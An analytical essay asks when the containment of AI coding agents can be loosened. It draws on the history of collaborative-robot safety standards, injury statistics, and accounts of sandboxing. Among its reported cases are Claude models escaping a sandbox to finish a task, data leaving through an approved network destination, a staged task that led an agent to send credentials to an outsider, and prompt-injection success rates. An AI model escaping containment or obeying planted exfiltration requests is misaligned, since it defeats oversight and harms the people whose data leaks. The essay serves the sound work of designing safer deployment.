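# When to loosen the containment of AI agents: what the safety standards for collaborative robots can and cannot teach

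## Fenced robots and sandboxed agents: the background

An industrial robot is a programmable mechanical arm that does a factory task, such as welding a car body or lifting castings out of a mould, without a person steering each movement. *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), a glossary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines it as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator" with three or more programmable axes, either fixed in place or mounted on a mobile platform. The manipulator is the arm, which ends in a gripper, welding torch or drill called the end-effector. A controller runs the program, and a worker usually teaches the robot its task from a hand-held control box, according to *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a technical manual from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator.

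According to Layne (2023), *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, the first robot in a car plant dates to 1961 and pulled parts out of a die casting machine. For decades afterwards, robots mostly worked in cages or cells, away from people. The cages made sense because an industrial arm moves fast, with a lot of energy, through a volume far larger than its base. Its movements are predictable only while the workpiece and the surroundings stay the same. A complex program may also contain movements so rare that workers do not expect them, or may call up a second program that runs at a different speed. And an ordinary arm does not detect that it has hit someone. In the first American robot death, in 1979, an arm that retrieved parts in a car plant struck a worker and kept running, and nobody found the victim for another 30 minutes.

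### What a fence achieves

When a robot works behind a barrier, engineers have to show only that the isolation works, which is usually much easier than showing that the robot itself is safe. Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014), in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, give this as the basis of safety in traditional robot installations. An inspector checks that the arm cannot reach over or through the fence, that opening the gate stops the machine, and that the machine cannot restart with someone inside. None of these checks involves reading the robot's program, so the owner can reprogram the arm without invalidating the safety argument, provided the reach stays the same and the gripper does not throw parts over the fence. The argument hardly depends on the robot's own behaviour, and Eder and colleagues note that designers could then make performance the main goal.

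Robot engineers distinguish three spaces around a robot. The maximum space is everything the arm, its tool and its workpiece could sweep through. Mechanical stops or software limits reduce this to the restricted space. The operating space is the part the current task uses, and it is often much smaller. The fence goes outside the restricted space because a fault or an odd program could send the arm anywhere within it.

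A fence can't keep everyone away from a robot, because somebody always has to go in. The first robot death that NIOSH, the US research institute for workplace safety, investigated happened in 1984, in a die casting cell with a safety rail on two sides and an interlocked gate (one that stops the robot when it opens). The worker went in without shutting off the power, and the back end of the robot pinned the worker against a steel pole. The worker had apparently thought that spot was safe because it was outside the arm's working zone.

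Later records look similar. Layne found 41 robot deaths in the United States between 1992 and 2017. In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power made contact with the victim, and 24 of the records mention maintenance. Half of those 24 deaths happened while someone was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. In a similar accident described by OSHA, a worker wiped the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor signaled the robot to resume, and the arm struck the worker.

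These numbers are small and come from a keyword search of death records. Without a count of the hours people spent near robots, they don't give an accident rate. Reports of serious injuries give slightly more detail about how robot arms hurt people. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 accidents in US severe-injury reports from 2015 to 2022. Fifty-four involved stationary robots, and the typical results were amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. A fence works well at keeping out people who have no reason to be inside, but it does much less to protect a worker who has to go in and clear a jam.

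### Grading the risk and choosing the protection

Before choosing any protection, engineers carry out a risk assessment. They list the hazards of a task and grade each one, usually by how bad the injury would be (severity), how often and how long a person is within reach (exposure), and whether that person could get out of the way in time (avoidance). A slow arm with a padded gripper that comes into contact with someone twice a day scores low, while a fast arm with a blade, next to a worker all shift, scores high.

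The grade is specific to the job. BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British printing of the international rules for robot installations, gives a small hot metal bolt as an example of a harmful load and a big box of paper tissues as an example of a harmless one. Where people and robots share a space, EU-OSHA, the European Union's workplace safety agency, also wants assessors to consider how often they touch and how the robot restarts after a contact.

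Designers then try first to remove the hazard, for instance by blunting the tool, lowering the speed or rearranging the job so nobody needs to reach in. Next, they guard against the hazards that remain with fences, interlocked gates and scanners. Warnings, training and protective clothing come last, because they depend on people noticing and complying. OSHA calls this a three-step approach and notes that it puts the burden mainly on the manufacturer and the integrator (the firm that builds the robot into a working installation), and only then on the employer. Flashing lights and warning signs have a place, but only alongside other safeguards.

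A fence comes in the middle of that order, and other safeguards can replace it. The robot standards set out four ways for a person and a working robot to share a space. Most engineers still know them by the names in ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), though the 2025 edition of the main robot standard, ISO 10218, renames two of the four.

| Mode | Rule | 2016 name | 2025 name |
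|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored stop | The robot stands still, with its power on and its controller checking for movement, while a person is in the shared space. | Safety-rated monitored stop | Monitored-standstill |
| Hand guiding | The robot moves only as a person leads it by hand. | Hand guiding | Hand-guided control |
| Speed and separation monitoring | The robot must always be able to stop before a person reaches it. | Speed and separation monitoring | Speed and separation monitoring |
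| Power and force limiting | The robot may touch a person, but the force and pressure must stay below set limits. | Power and force limiting | Power and force limiting |

Monitored stop is the simplest of the four collaborative types to implement, according to Robotics Center's glossary entry *Safety-Rated Monitored Stop*. The 2025 edition of the standard moved it from that group to the general safety functions, near speed limits and restart interlocks.

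All four modes give up the great advantage of a fence, which is that it works whatever the controller does. A monitored stop works only if the controller holds the arm still every time, and a force limit works only if the arm stays under it. The safety argument therefore has to cover the robot's own technology again, which is why Eder and colleagues expect collaborative work to need a far more extensive assessment of the robot and its surroundings.

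### A coding agent and what contains it

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out many steps, such as running commands, editing files or sending requests. When asked to fix a failing test, it reads the code, edits a file, runs the test, looks at the error and tries again, perhaps for hours.

A company might use a coding agent to fix bugs in its billing software. The agent runs on the same network as the customer database, the passwords for the cloud servers and the system that sends new code to customers. It needs none of these to fix most bugs, but could do serious damage with any of them.

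Containment is everything that limits what the agent can reach or do, and it has three parts. The sandbox is an isolated computing environment that blocks access to files, networks or credentials outside it, so our agent can access only a copy of the billing code. Permissions determine which of the remaining actions the agent may take freely, which need approval and which are forbidden. Monitoring means recording or inspecting what the agent does, live or afterwards, so that someone can step in.

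Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes all three in use. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, began with permissions alone. It could read files freely but had to ask before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic then added a sandbox, in which the agent can write inside its project folder and has no network access by default, and permission requests fell by 84%. For monitoring, administrators have event logs, and small models inspect what a tool returns before the agent reads it.

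The sandbox is the counterpart of the fence, and Anthropic argues for it much as Eder and colleagues describe for the robot cell. If credentials never enter the sandbox, they cannot leak from it, whether the cause is a careless user, a model that finds an unexpected route to its goal, or an outside attacker. Training the model to behave well, by contrast, affects only what the agent tends to do. Anthropic also concludes that strict containment allows looser supervision, and it supplies a container (a packaged, isolated environment) in which the agent can run without approvals.

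A supervisor can watch a fenced robot through the wire mesh, but a sandbox can make an AI agent harder to monitor. When Anthropic put its desktop agent, Cowork, inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer within the real one), the virtual machine also kept out the customers' own security software. Administrators can fetch logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. Strengthening one part of containment can weaken another, and a company that assesses its sandbox and its monitoring separately could easily miss this.

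The terms for grading robot risk apply fairly easily to AI agents. Severity is the most damage the agent could do with the access it has, which Anthropic calls the blast radius. Exposure is how often the agent runs with that access, and avoidance is whether anyone can stop or undo an action in time. These are harder to quantify for agents than for robots, because company networks differ from one another much more than workers' bodies do.

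### The question, and a test for the comparison

Companies are already taking these barriers down. A year before it wrote its account, Anthropic would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to bring down an internal service. It now gives such access routinely, because the agents do work that once needed a person or a team, and the company loses more and more by holding them back. At our imaginary company, the developers will want the agent to download software packages, then to read customers' bug reports, and eventually to release its own fixes, and each request will require a new opening in the sandbox.

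Under the safety standards for collaborative robots, the case for loosening a robot's containment is based on measured distances, forces and failure rates. This approach may work only for physical hazards, in which case it has little to offer a company with a coding agent, or it may rest on more general principles that also apply to software.

Applying the robot standards to AI agents is an argument by analogy, and nobody appears to have published a full transfer of the standards to software agents. Arguments of this kind go wrong when they rest on resemblance, such as the likeness between a sandbox and a fence on a diagram. A better method is to find the premise that made the original rule work and check whether it holds in the new case. If it does, the rule carries over, and if it doesn't, the rule loses its support, regardless of how similar the two cases look.

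A fence works because a robot arm can only hurt a person within its reach, and because inspectors can establish that reach without knowing what the robot will do. Similarly, a coding agent cannot delete a database it has no connection to. But reach is much harder to establish on a network than on a factory floor. Anthropic reports that an outside researcher showed files could leave the sandbox through an approved destination, one that the product needs to function. Every part worked as designed, and the software at the boundary let the traffic through because the address was approved. The case somewhat resembles that of the steel pole in 1984, because in both cases people thought a spot was safe after drawing the danger zone too small.

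The second premise is weaker. A factory fence keeps people out. It hardly has to keep the robot in, because the robot is bolted down, its arm has a limited reach, and it never looks for a gap. Anthropic has seen Claude models get out of a sandbox to finish a task. If the contained system may search for openings, an inspector can no longer ignore what it is likely to do. This weakens the analogy, but perhaps not fatally. Anthropic also found that the standard, long-tested isolation software held up across its products, and that the weak points were in the parts Anthropic had built itself. "Show that the isolation works" may still be a reasonable requirement for the well-tested components.

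Roboticists have faced a version of this problem. Eder and colleagues examined draft rules for collaborative robots and found that they assumed a finished system whose hazards experts could predict before it was switched on. A robot that learns new tasks by watching a worker breaks that assumption. They proposed keeping the rules but moving part of the checking to run time, with monitors that compare the robot's behavior against stated safety requirements and block any violation. A coding agent breaks the same assumption from the start, because it makes a new plan for every bug.

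## How the standards let the fence come down

The fence came down over about thirty years, through successive editions of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, and R15.06, its American counterpart. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) dates R15.06 to 1982.

Neither document is a law, but in the European Union a manufacturer who followed ISO's 2006 edition could presume that the robot met the matching requirements of the Machinery Directive, the law on machine safety. Fryman and Matthias (2012), in *Safety of Industrial Robots*, report that companies interested in closer work between people and robots had avoided trying it while no standard covered it. Fryman worked at the trade association that developed R15.06, and Matthias worked at the robot maker ABB.

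| Year | Document | What became possible | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | ISO 10218, first edition | Automatic work behind barriers | People stay out of reach |
| 2006 | ISO 10218-1 | Working beside a running robot, in an area inside the fenced cell | One of three flat limits on speed, power or force |
| 2011 | ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2 | Four collaborative modes | Risk assessment and reliable controls |
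| 2016 | ISO/TS 15066 | Contact with a working robot, within stated numbers | A separate limit for each region of the body |
| 2025 | ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2 | The same kinds of shared work, now within the main standard | More than 20 required safety functions |

### A first opening, inside the cage

Early industrial robots were hydraulic, large and powerful, and Fryman and Matthias describe their controls as simple and "not truly reliable". Builders therefore caged them without needing injury data.

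Both standards kept this approach in their 1992 editions. ISO wrote its edition mostly for robot manufacturers, and Fryman, in *Updating the Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, later faulted it for giving integrators no significant guidance. The American committee gave integrators more guidance, and in 1999 it also introduced a structured risk assessment that goes through each task and its hazards, since no two installations are alike. With that method, an engineer could at least ask whether a particular task needed a fence.

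In June 2006 ISO replaced its 1992 edition with *Robots for industrial environments* (2006), which included criteria for "collaborating" robots. It defined the collaborative workspace as lying "within the safeguarded space of the robot work cell". The outer fence therefore stayed, but a person could now work in a defined area inside it while the robot was running. The clause on collaboration ran to about a page, and the companion part for integrators was still in preparation. This step had become conceivable because manufacturers had begun to build selected control features to a stated level of reliability. Fryman credits these "safety-rated" features with enabling the collaborative modes that followed.

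*Requirements for Safe Robots* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2009) lists the three conditions that ISO attached, at least one of which had to hold: the tool tip or its mounting flange moved at no more than 0.25 metres per second, the dynamic power stayed within 80 watts, or the static force stayed within 150 newtons, roughly the weight of a 15-kilogram load. These limits are the same for a fingertip and a throat. They are also far from equivalent. Mechanical power is force times speed, so a robot moving at 0.25 metres per second would have to push with 320 newtons to reach 80 watts, and the speed condition alone does not limit force.

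It is unclear where the ISO limits came from. In *The "DLR Crash Report"*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues guessed, as outsiders, that no biomechanical analysis lay behind them. The team also ran tests, using the German Automobile Club's crash-test methods to drive robots into dummies and into a stand-in for a dummy's head. The robots ranged from a lightweight arm of about 15 kilograms to an industrial machine of 2,350 kilograms. At speeds up to 2 metres per second, eight times the ISO figure, the head injury scores stayed in the lowest band of the car industry's scale, even for the heaviest robot. But the chest scores for that robot had already reached the next band at 2 metres per second, and at about 4 it compressed the dummy's chest to a potentially lethal degree. The researchers judged the ISO limits unnecessarily restrictive and "overly undifferentiated" for free, blunt impacts.

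Their results are not conclusive. Haddadin and colleagues concede that the car industry designed its head injury measure mainly to separate life-threatening injuries from lesser ones, so a good score does not rule out a bruise or a cut. They also found that a robot can be a serious threat when it clamps a person against something, in some positions even if the arm is light. The team also had an interest in looser limits, because it had developed the lightweight arm, and the robot maker KUKA, which sold a version of that arm, helped pay for the crash report.

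German figures from the same period suggest that ISO's flat force limit of 150 newtons was too strict for a few parts of the body and too lax for most. In *Design of workplaces with collaborative robots*, BGIA (2009), the research institute of Germany's workplace accident insurers, gave separate limits for 15 regions of the body. For clamping, it allowed 220 newtons on the thigh but only 35 on the front of the neck. Its clamping limit was above ISO's in five regions and below it in nine. But BGIA had taken its values from a survey of the literature, and called them "orientation values" that later research might change.

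### Four modes, two of them unfinished

In 2011 ISO revised the part for manufacturers and published the missing part for integrators. Together, the two parts described all four collaborative modes. The United States aligned R15.06 with both parts in 2012.

Fryman and Matthias acknowledge that this was unusual. Standards committees normally write down proven practice, but here experts from industry and research were developing the knowledge and the standard at the same time, and the new functions had not yet been used extensively in practice. They thought that engineers could build only monitored stop and hand guiding with the technology of the day. For speed and separation monitoring, the available safety sensors could detect that something had entered a fixed zone, but could not track a person's position or direction. For power and force limiting, the biomechanical data was "still very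 scant".

Permitting a new mode does little harm until people can use it, but it becomes dangerous if products arrive before the quantitative guidance. ISO's 2011 text described each mode only briefly. The quantitative guidance was to follow in a separate document, which took almost five more years. In the meantime, the case for going ahead was largely economic. Fences and safety equipment cost money, fenced robots take up floor space, and Fryman and Matthias expected that having people and robots share work would make robots worthwhile for production that changes too often to automate completely.

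Before the force limits became official, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, commissioned a study of the limits and the methods for testing them, *Collision and injury criteria when working with collaborative robots* (2012). Part of the study's purpose was to assess whether the proposed approach was likely to protect people adequately.

### Limits for each part of the body

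In February 2016, ISO published limits on how much force and pressure a robot should put on each part of a worker's body. The limits appeared in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification, which is a type of document ISO uses for subjects still under development. Integrators could now use the limits to design jobs in which the robot would sometimes touch the worker. Many of the values draw on studies of when pressure begins to hurt.

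The standards let the fence come down only under certain conditions. *ISO/TS 15066, Robots and robotic devices*, a summary for machine builders, lists two: no sharp or cutting objects in the contact area, and no contact with the head or throat wherever integrators can reasonably prevent it. ISO also required a comprehensive risk assessment that covers the workplace as well as the robot.

ISO expected the force and power values in *Robots and robotic devices* (2016) to change in later editions, and a note in the introduction reads "Collaborative operation is a developing field". The limits are in an informative annex, so they are guidance, not requirements. According to *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, from DGUV, the umbrella body of the German accident insurers, the earlier German limits were based on a literature study and estimated factors. Two research projects later measured limits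 for sudden impacts directly.

Test methods also lagged. BGIA had described measuring principles in 2009, but American integrators did not get a document on testing robots against the 2016 limits until 2018. Robotics 24/7's *RIA Standards Committee releases all-new methods and metrics for collaborative robot testing* presented those methods as brand new to the industry. By then, fenceless robots already had official acceptance. In a 2017 leaflet, DGUV stated that force-limited systems could run without fences or light curtains (beams that stop the machine when someone breaks them). It also noted that manufacturers, users and even certification bodies still needed practical guidance.

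Manufacturers hadn't waited either. When the specification came out, Universal Robots, which called itself the leading maker of collaborative robots, announced that its patented safety system complied with the new guidelines. The company expected regulation to evolve as users became "more familiar and at ease with our innovative technology". Familiarity may well make people more willing to stand next to a robot, but it is weak evidence that doing so is safe.

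ISO allowed contact before anyone had good data on how much contact people can take. That was probably defensible because ISO meant to set the limits where contact starts to hurt, well below serious injury. If a limit was somewhat too high and the robot kept to it, the likely result was a bruise, which the worker would notice at once and could report. The company from the previous section can't assume the same about its coding agent when it opens the sandbox on provisional evidence. If it lets the agent send data to an outside address and the rule is slightly too generous, the leak could be large and go unnoticed. A provisional limit therefore seems acceptable for an agent only where a mistake would be small and visible.

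### More than 20 safety functions

The third edition of ISO 10218 appeared in February 2025. It took nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). American and Canadian committees were still preparing their own versions when it appeared. The new edition incorporated the content of the 2016 specification ISO/TS 15066 and, for the first time, included some cybersecurity requirements. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a research review, concludes that the new edition reaffirms the 2016 specification's core practice on safety.

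The largest change for manufacturers concerns safety functions, the parts of the control system whose failure would immediately raise the risk. Nelson Shea, who chaired the committee and works for Universal Robots, writes in *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025) that the 2011 edition required only a few and the 2025 edition requires more than 20. The functions in ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) include speed-limit monitoring, a cap on stopping time, and an interlock that prevents an unintended restart.

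Factories changed less than the jump from a few required functions to more than 20 suggests. Nelson Shea says that much of the new text spells out what careful readers could infer from the old one, and that manufacturers were already supplying some of these functions. But she says every manufacturer now has gaps to close, and she expects the 2011 edition to remain available until about spring 2027. For about fourteen years, companies could install robots for shared work under a standard that did not explicitly require all the functions its committee now considers necessary.

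ISO also brought back fixed limits similar to those of 2006, but now uses them to sort robots into two classes, which determine how strict the requirements for their safety functions are. KAN's *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots*, from a German commission that represents workplace safety in standardization, gives the boundary. Class I covers robots with an arm weighing at most 10 kilograms, a force of at most 50 newtons and a speed of at most 250 millimetres per second. These robots face much lower requirements. The speed limit is the same as in 2006, but the force limit is only a third as high, and a robot now has to stay within all three limits, whereas in 2006 staying within any one was enough.

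Despite these published standards, some companies are still unsure what they are allowed to do. In June 2026 the British regulator announced a project to write the country's first joint industry guidance on collaborative robots. According to HSE Network's *HSE Launches New Collaborative Robotics Safety Guidance* (2026), one obstacle was that businesses feared breaking existing safety law.

### What the accident record can show

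If removing fences was a mistake, injury records should show it. Three American studies seem to offer a way to check.

Layne counted 41 deaths, 83% of which involved stationary robots. The count's main weakness is that it ends in 2017, and ISO published its contact limits only in 2016. Nearly all of the deaths happened before the limits were published, so the count is very weak evidence of what happened once companies took the fences down.

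The period covered by *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, 2015 to 2022, fits better. It includes 54 accidents with stationary robots, which caused 66 injuries, and 23 with mobile robots, which caused 27, mainly fractures of the legs and feet. The researchers looked for patterns in the short narrative in each report, and recommended guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect a single hand or foot. But the reports cover only severe injuries, so they would include a fenced robot that cuts off one finger but not a force-limited robot that bruises someone every week. Suresh and colleagues add that the earlier studies did not examine robot types or operating conditions in any detail.

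The Ohio study is the largest of the three. Suresh and colleagues searched compensation claims from 2001 to 2020 for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "manipulator". Three reviewers read each of the 2,399 hits and kept 1,076. They classed 815 of these (75.7%) as involving collaborative applications. This does not necessarily mean that robots without fences cause three quarters of all robot injuries.

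The reviewers' definition of that class rules this out. They coded a claim as collaborative if it involved an application "such as assembly, material handling, quality inspection, and welding". Ordinary fenced robots do all of those jobs, and the reviewers had only narratives of one to three sentences to work from. The claims also start in 2001, five years before ISO had any criteria for collaborating robots.

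The reviewers recorded separately whether the robot was in a cage. It was uncaged in 336 claims (31.2%), caged in 150 (13.9%), and of unknown status in 590 (54.8%). Since only 336 robots were uncaged, at least 479 of the 815 "collaborative" claims, almost three in five, involved a robot that was caged or of unknown status. In 202 of all the claims, the robot had no power. About a fifth of the claims were for overexertion, such as a strained back from loading parts, and another tenth were for falls.

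Suresh and colleagues also report that robot-related claims in Ohio fell by 51% between 2001 and 2020, and that those with eight or more days off work fell by 61%. They suggest that this may be evidence that the newer standards worked, which is possible. If Ohio's factories had more robots in 2020 than in 2001, the risk per robot fell even faster than the claims did. But the researchers could not calculate rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers. The data also leave out most very large employers, which insure themselves, and end in 2020, the year of the pandemic shutdowns. The editions that allowed robots to work without fences also required better controls, so a fall in injuries would not show which change was responsible, or whether the controls offset a risk added by removing the fences.

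None of the three studies measures exposure, and comparing injuries without it can mislead. Suppose a company has 100 fenced robots and 10 unfenced ones, and in one year the fenced robots injure two people and the unfenced robots injure one. The fenced robots cause twice as many injuries in total, but the unfenced ones cause five times as many per robot. If workers spend 10 hours a year within reach of each fenced robot and 1,000 hours within reach of each unfenced one, the fenced robots cause twenty times as many injuries per hour within reach.

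None of these three results is wrong. The rate per hour matters to a worker about to step into a cell, but the rate per robot matters more to a company deciding whether to remove a fence, because removing it multiplies the hours people spend near the robot. To calculate either rate, researchers would need to know how many robots of each kind were running and how long people spent near them, ideally for similar jobs with and without fences. Without those figures, the accident record can't show whether taking down the fences was safe.

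A company that loosens an AI agent's containment could easily avoid half of this problem. It can log how long each agent runs and with which permissions, and keep some agents doing similar work in the strict sandbox for comparison. Counting the harm is harder. A worker knows when a robot has broken a finger, but a company might not find out for months that an agent copied customer records to the wrong place, and if it loosened the monitoring along with the sandbox, it might never find out. A low number of incidents would then be reassuring only if the company also knew what share of incidents it could detect.

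## What is approved is the application, not the robot

The reviewers of the Ohio injury claims counted a robot as collaborative if it did a job such as assembly or welding. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, quoted in IDEC's *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026), instead defines a collaborative application as "an application that contains one or more collaborative tasks". A collaborative task is any part of the robot's sequence in which a person and the robot application are inside the same safeguarded space. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, sensors and scanners, not only fences, can now protect that space. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for robot systems in an industrial environment* (2020), a draft of the new edition, notes that one application can mix collaborative tasks with ordinary ones. An arm might weld alone for a minute and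 then hold out the part for a worker to inspect, and only the inspection would be collaborative.

The word "application" covers much more than the robot. In BSI's text, the robot is the arm, its controller and the means of programming it. A robot system is the robot plus a gripper or other tool and that tool's sensors and equipment. A robot application is that system plus the workpieces, the task program and any supporting machinery.

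When a robot arm is behind a fence, its owner can reprogram it without affecting the safety argument. In a collaborative application, the engineers' assessment covers both the program and the parts the robot handles, so changing either can require a new assessment.

The 2025 edition does not use the term "collaborative robot", on the grounds that engineers can validate only an application as collaborative. In Manufacturing Dive, John Jakomin, co-founder of the robot company Slip Robotics, called the change an "overdue correction". A robot sold as a "cobot" therefore does not arrive approved for any particular job. *Guidelines for safe collaborative robot design and implementation*, from the Australian state regulator SafeWork NSW, lists eight factors that can make such a robot unsafe to work beside, including the task (welding, for example), the workpiece (chemicals) and the tool (a drill).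 Location also matters, so OSHA wants separate risk assessments even for identical robots in the same plant, since one may stand next to a wall and the other next to a walkway.

### The weak arm with a knife

The usual hard case is a weak arm that holds a knife. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* (2016) reports that Nelson Shea raised it at a robot safety conference. She asked whether using a "wimpy" robot, one limited in power and force, to handle a knife is an acceptable collaborative application. She said it is not, and that the robot needs proper guarding.

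The reason is that injury depends on pressure, which is force divided by the area of contact. A3, the American automation trade association, gives the example of five pounds of force applied through a boxing glove, which won't leave a bruise, and through the point of a screwdriver, which can hurt. As a rough calculation, suppose an arm presses with 50 newtons, the most a Class I robot may exert. The pressure is 0.5 newtons per square millimetre over a rounded pad of 100 square millimetres. It is 250 newtons per square millimetre, five hundred times as much, along 20 millimetres of a blade with an edge a hundredth of a millimetre wide.

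A lower force limit doesn't solve the problem, because cutting the material takes about the same force as cutting a person. Robotics 24/7's *Are Collaborative Robots Really Safe and Easy to Use?* points out that force control sensitive enough to prevent a cut would also stop the robot from cutting.

The knife rules out contact, but a person can still share the space with the arm if a guard covers the blade or the arm stops whenever someone comes near. A large industrial arm can also be part of a collaborative application, because BSI allows a separate protective device, rather than the robot itself, to provide the necessary safety function.

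### Who has to show what

ISO (2025) describes the robot as "partly completed machinery" and explains that the standard has two parts because the hazards vary with the use. A maker can measure how quickly an arm stops, but can't know whether the customer will fit a suction cup or a knife. The table lists the resulting duties and their nearest counterparts for an AI agent. The counterparts are an analogy and not part of any standard.

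| Role | Must show | Must hand on | Counterpart for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot maker (Part 1) | The safety functions work as required, and the arm stops within a measured time and distance | Intended use, stopping data, details of the safety functions | The model's developer, who tests how the model behaves, including under attack |
| Integrator (Part 2) | The safeguards deal with the risks of this particular application | The risk assessment and a handbook for the whole cell | Whoever connects the model to tools, data and credentials |
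| Employer | The installed cell passed its acceptance test and nobody has changed its safety settings since | Procedures and training for the workers | The company that runs the agent |

The integrator has the most to document. OSHA expects a written risk assessment before the robot goes into service, preferably with the affected workers taking part, and expects the employer to receive the results. BSI's list of the handbook's contents includes the tools, the restricted space, emergencies, remote interventions and cybersecurity.

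Employers should check the integrator's work themselves. OSHA wants them to verify the installation before first start-up and to recheck stopping performance and safety distances periodically. It also suggests comparing checksums, short codes that change if the safety settings are altered. A company could likewise compare checksums of the file that sets its agent's permissions, at almost no cost.

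ISO does not cover the employer's duties in detail, so the American standard now has a third part for users, which its committee approved in October 2025, according to The Robot Report's *A3 releases full three-part national safety standard for industrial robots* (2026). The reason is that the risk often comes from how people use, reconfigure or maintain a robot over time (Robotics & Automation News, 2026).

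Part 2 applies to whoever does the integration, including buyers who assemble the equipment themselves. Nelson Shea warns that many of these buyers assume it doesn't apply to them. Of these rules, this one may be the most useful for AI agents. A company that connects a coding agent to its customer database has done an integrator's work and should assess the risk as an integrator would, even if it thinks of itself as a customer.

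A model's developer can supply figures like those a robot maker supplies. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark that hides hostile instructions in the material an agent works with, attacks on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. But a company can't tell from these figures how much harm a successful attack would do, because that depends on what the company has connected to the model.

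### One model family in three kinds of containment

For AI agents, the rule would mean that a company can approve a model only with particular tools, data, users and limits, because no model by itself is safe or unsafe to release from containment. The rule works for robots because much of the danger comes from things the robot's maker neither supplies nor controls, and the same seems true of agents. Anthropic notes that an agent with read-only access to a database is suitable for far wider use than one that can write to a live system.

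An agent's equivalent of a robot's knife is often a credential. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a task that looked routine but included sending secret credentials to an outsider. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs because it followed instructions, which is also what makes it useful. Anthropic says a human contractor would have done the same, because the request came from a legitimate user. It concludes that only limits on the agent's files and network connections would have prevented the leak.

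Anthropic nevertheless held back a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 because it judged the damage it could do too great. The decision was partly about the model's surroundings, since Anthropic expects wider release of similarly capable models to become appropriate as defenders harden critical systems and safeguards mature.

The same company runs its Claude models in three kinds of containment. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers and cannot see the user's files. It can do little damage there, but it also can't do much work on those files. Claude Code runs on a developer's machine and relies on the developer to judge requests that go beyond its sandbox. Cowork, for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine that contains only the folders the user has selected, and passwords stay outside it.

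Claude Code and Cowork are contained differently because they have different users. Developers can read commands, and they already install software from untrusted sources several times a week. Anthropic therefore thought they could evaluate a permission request, but did not expect the same of an office worker shown a line of code. It concluded that if judging an exception takes expertise the typical user lacks, the boundary should be absolute and always on. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox can let a command run unsandboxed, and one click from a tired user may be enough to allow it. In the first version of Cowork, no component could make an exception.

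Whether the robot standards apply also depends on who is present. ISO 10218 is written for adults working in places closed to the public, so it does not cover an arm that serves customers in a shop, even if the same arm is approved for use in a factory.

Anthropic later moved Cowork's agent control loop out of the virtual machine and left only code execution inside, because any fault while the machine was starting made the product unusable. Anthropic judges that this reduced security only slightly, because the virtual machine still restricts which files and network the code can access. Under the robot rule, this was still a changed application that needed a new assessment, even though the model was the same. Anthropic explains its reasoning well but gives no incident rates for the three settings, so we can't tell from its account whether each design suits its users.

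### Capability and permission

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) turns a similar idea into an approval procedure for the oil company ExxonMobil. Each agent gets a capability level from C1 to C5 for what it can do, and an autonomy level from A1 to A5 for what the company lets it do. Reviewers assess capability first, and that level caps autonomy, so an agent at C3 can be allowed A3 at most. They then examine the model together with the software around it and the organization's constraints, and choose an autonomy level at which the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, where the agent acts only when a person calls it, the application needs a redesign.

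One of their two deployed examples finds and repairs gaps in drilling sensor data. Each sub-agent reaches only C3, but together they can find a gap, diagnose the cause and start a repair, so the whole system is rated C4. Someone who reviewed only the sub-agents individually would have missed this. ExxonMobil runs the system at A3, where a person supervises and approves consequential actions, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data.

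The second system helps oil field engineers, who have to review about 20,000 field reports a year. It rates C3, but ExxonMobil limits it to giving advice (A2). Nobody can check its conclusions against an independent record, or undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well.

Zheng and colleagues believe these cases show that the framework manages risk effectively. The cases show that a company can use it, but the paper reports no incident figures and leaves the central question, whether the risk is acceptable, to ExxonMobil's existing questionnaires. The two grades are also not fully independent. Anthropic finds that more capable models are better at getting around restrictions, so replacing a C3 model with a C5 model could raise the risk even if the allowed level stayed at A2. Limits on what an agent may do also depend on the controls that enforce them. ExxonMobil's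 data system has some, including caps on repeated steps and logs that nobody can alter.

### An agent with no fixed task

All of this assumes there is an application to approve. A robot may run the same program for months, but a general agent gets a new task with every prompt and new tools with every connector (a link to another program or service). Anthropic says Cowork can reach only the selected folder "until the user adds connectors". If the application changes every few minutes, a company can't assess each version before it runs.

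It could instead approve classes of task and tool. Part 2 of ISO 10218 offers a modest precedent. It has a clause on systems that let an arm exchange its tools, so an integrator can presumably assess a set of tools in advance. For the company with the billing software, one class might cover editing a copy of the billing code, running its tests and proposing changes that a developer must accept. The developers could then give the agent any prompt they liked, because no prompt would extend its access. The possible effects of the actions define the class. Zheng and colleagues make this kind of distinction when they treat a coding agent's change to a shared code repository as reversible, but not an agent's commands to an industrial chemical process.

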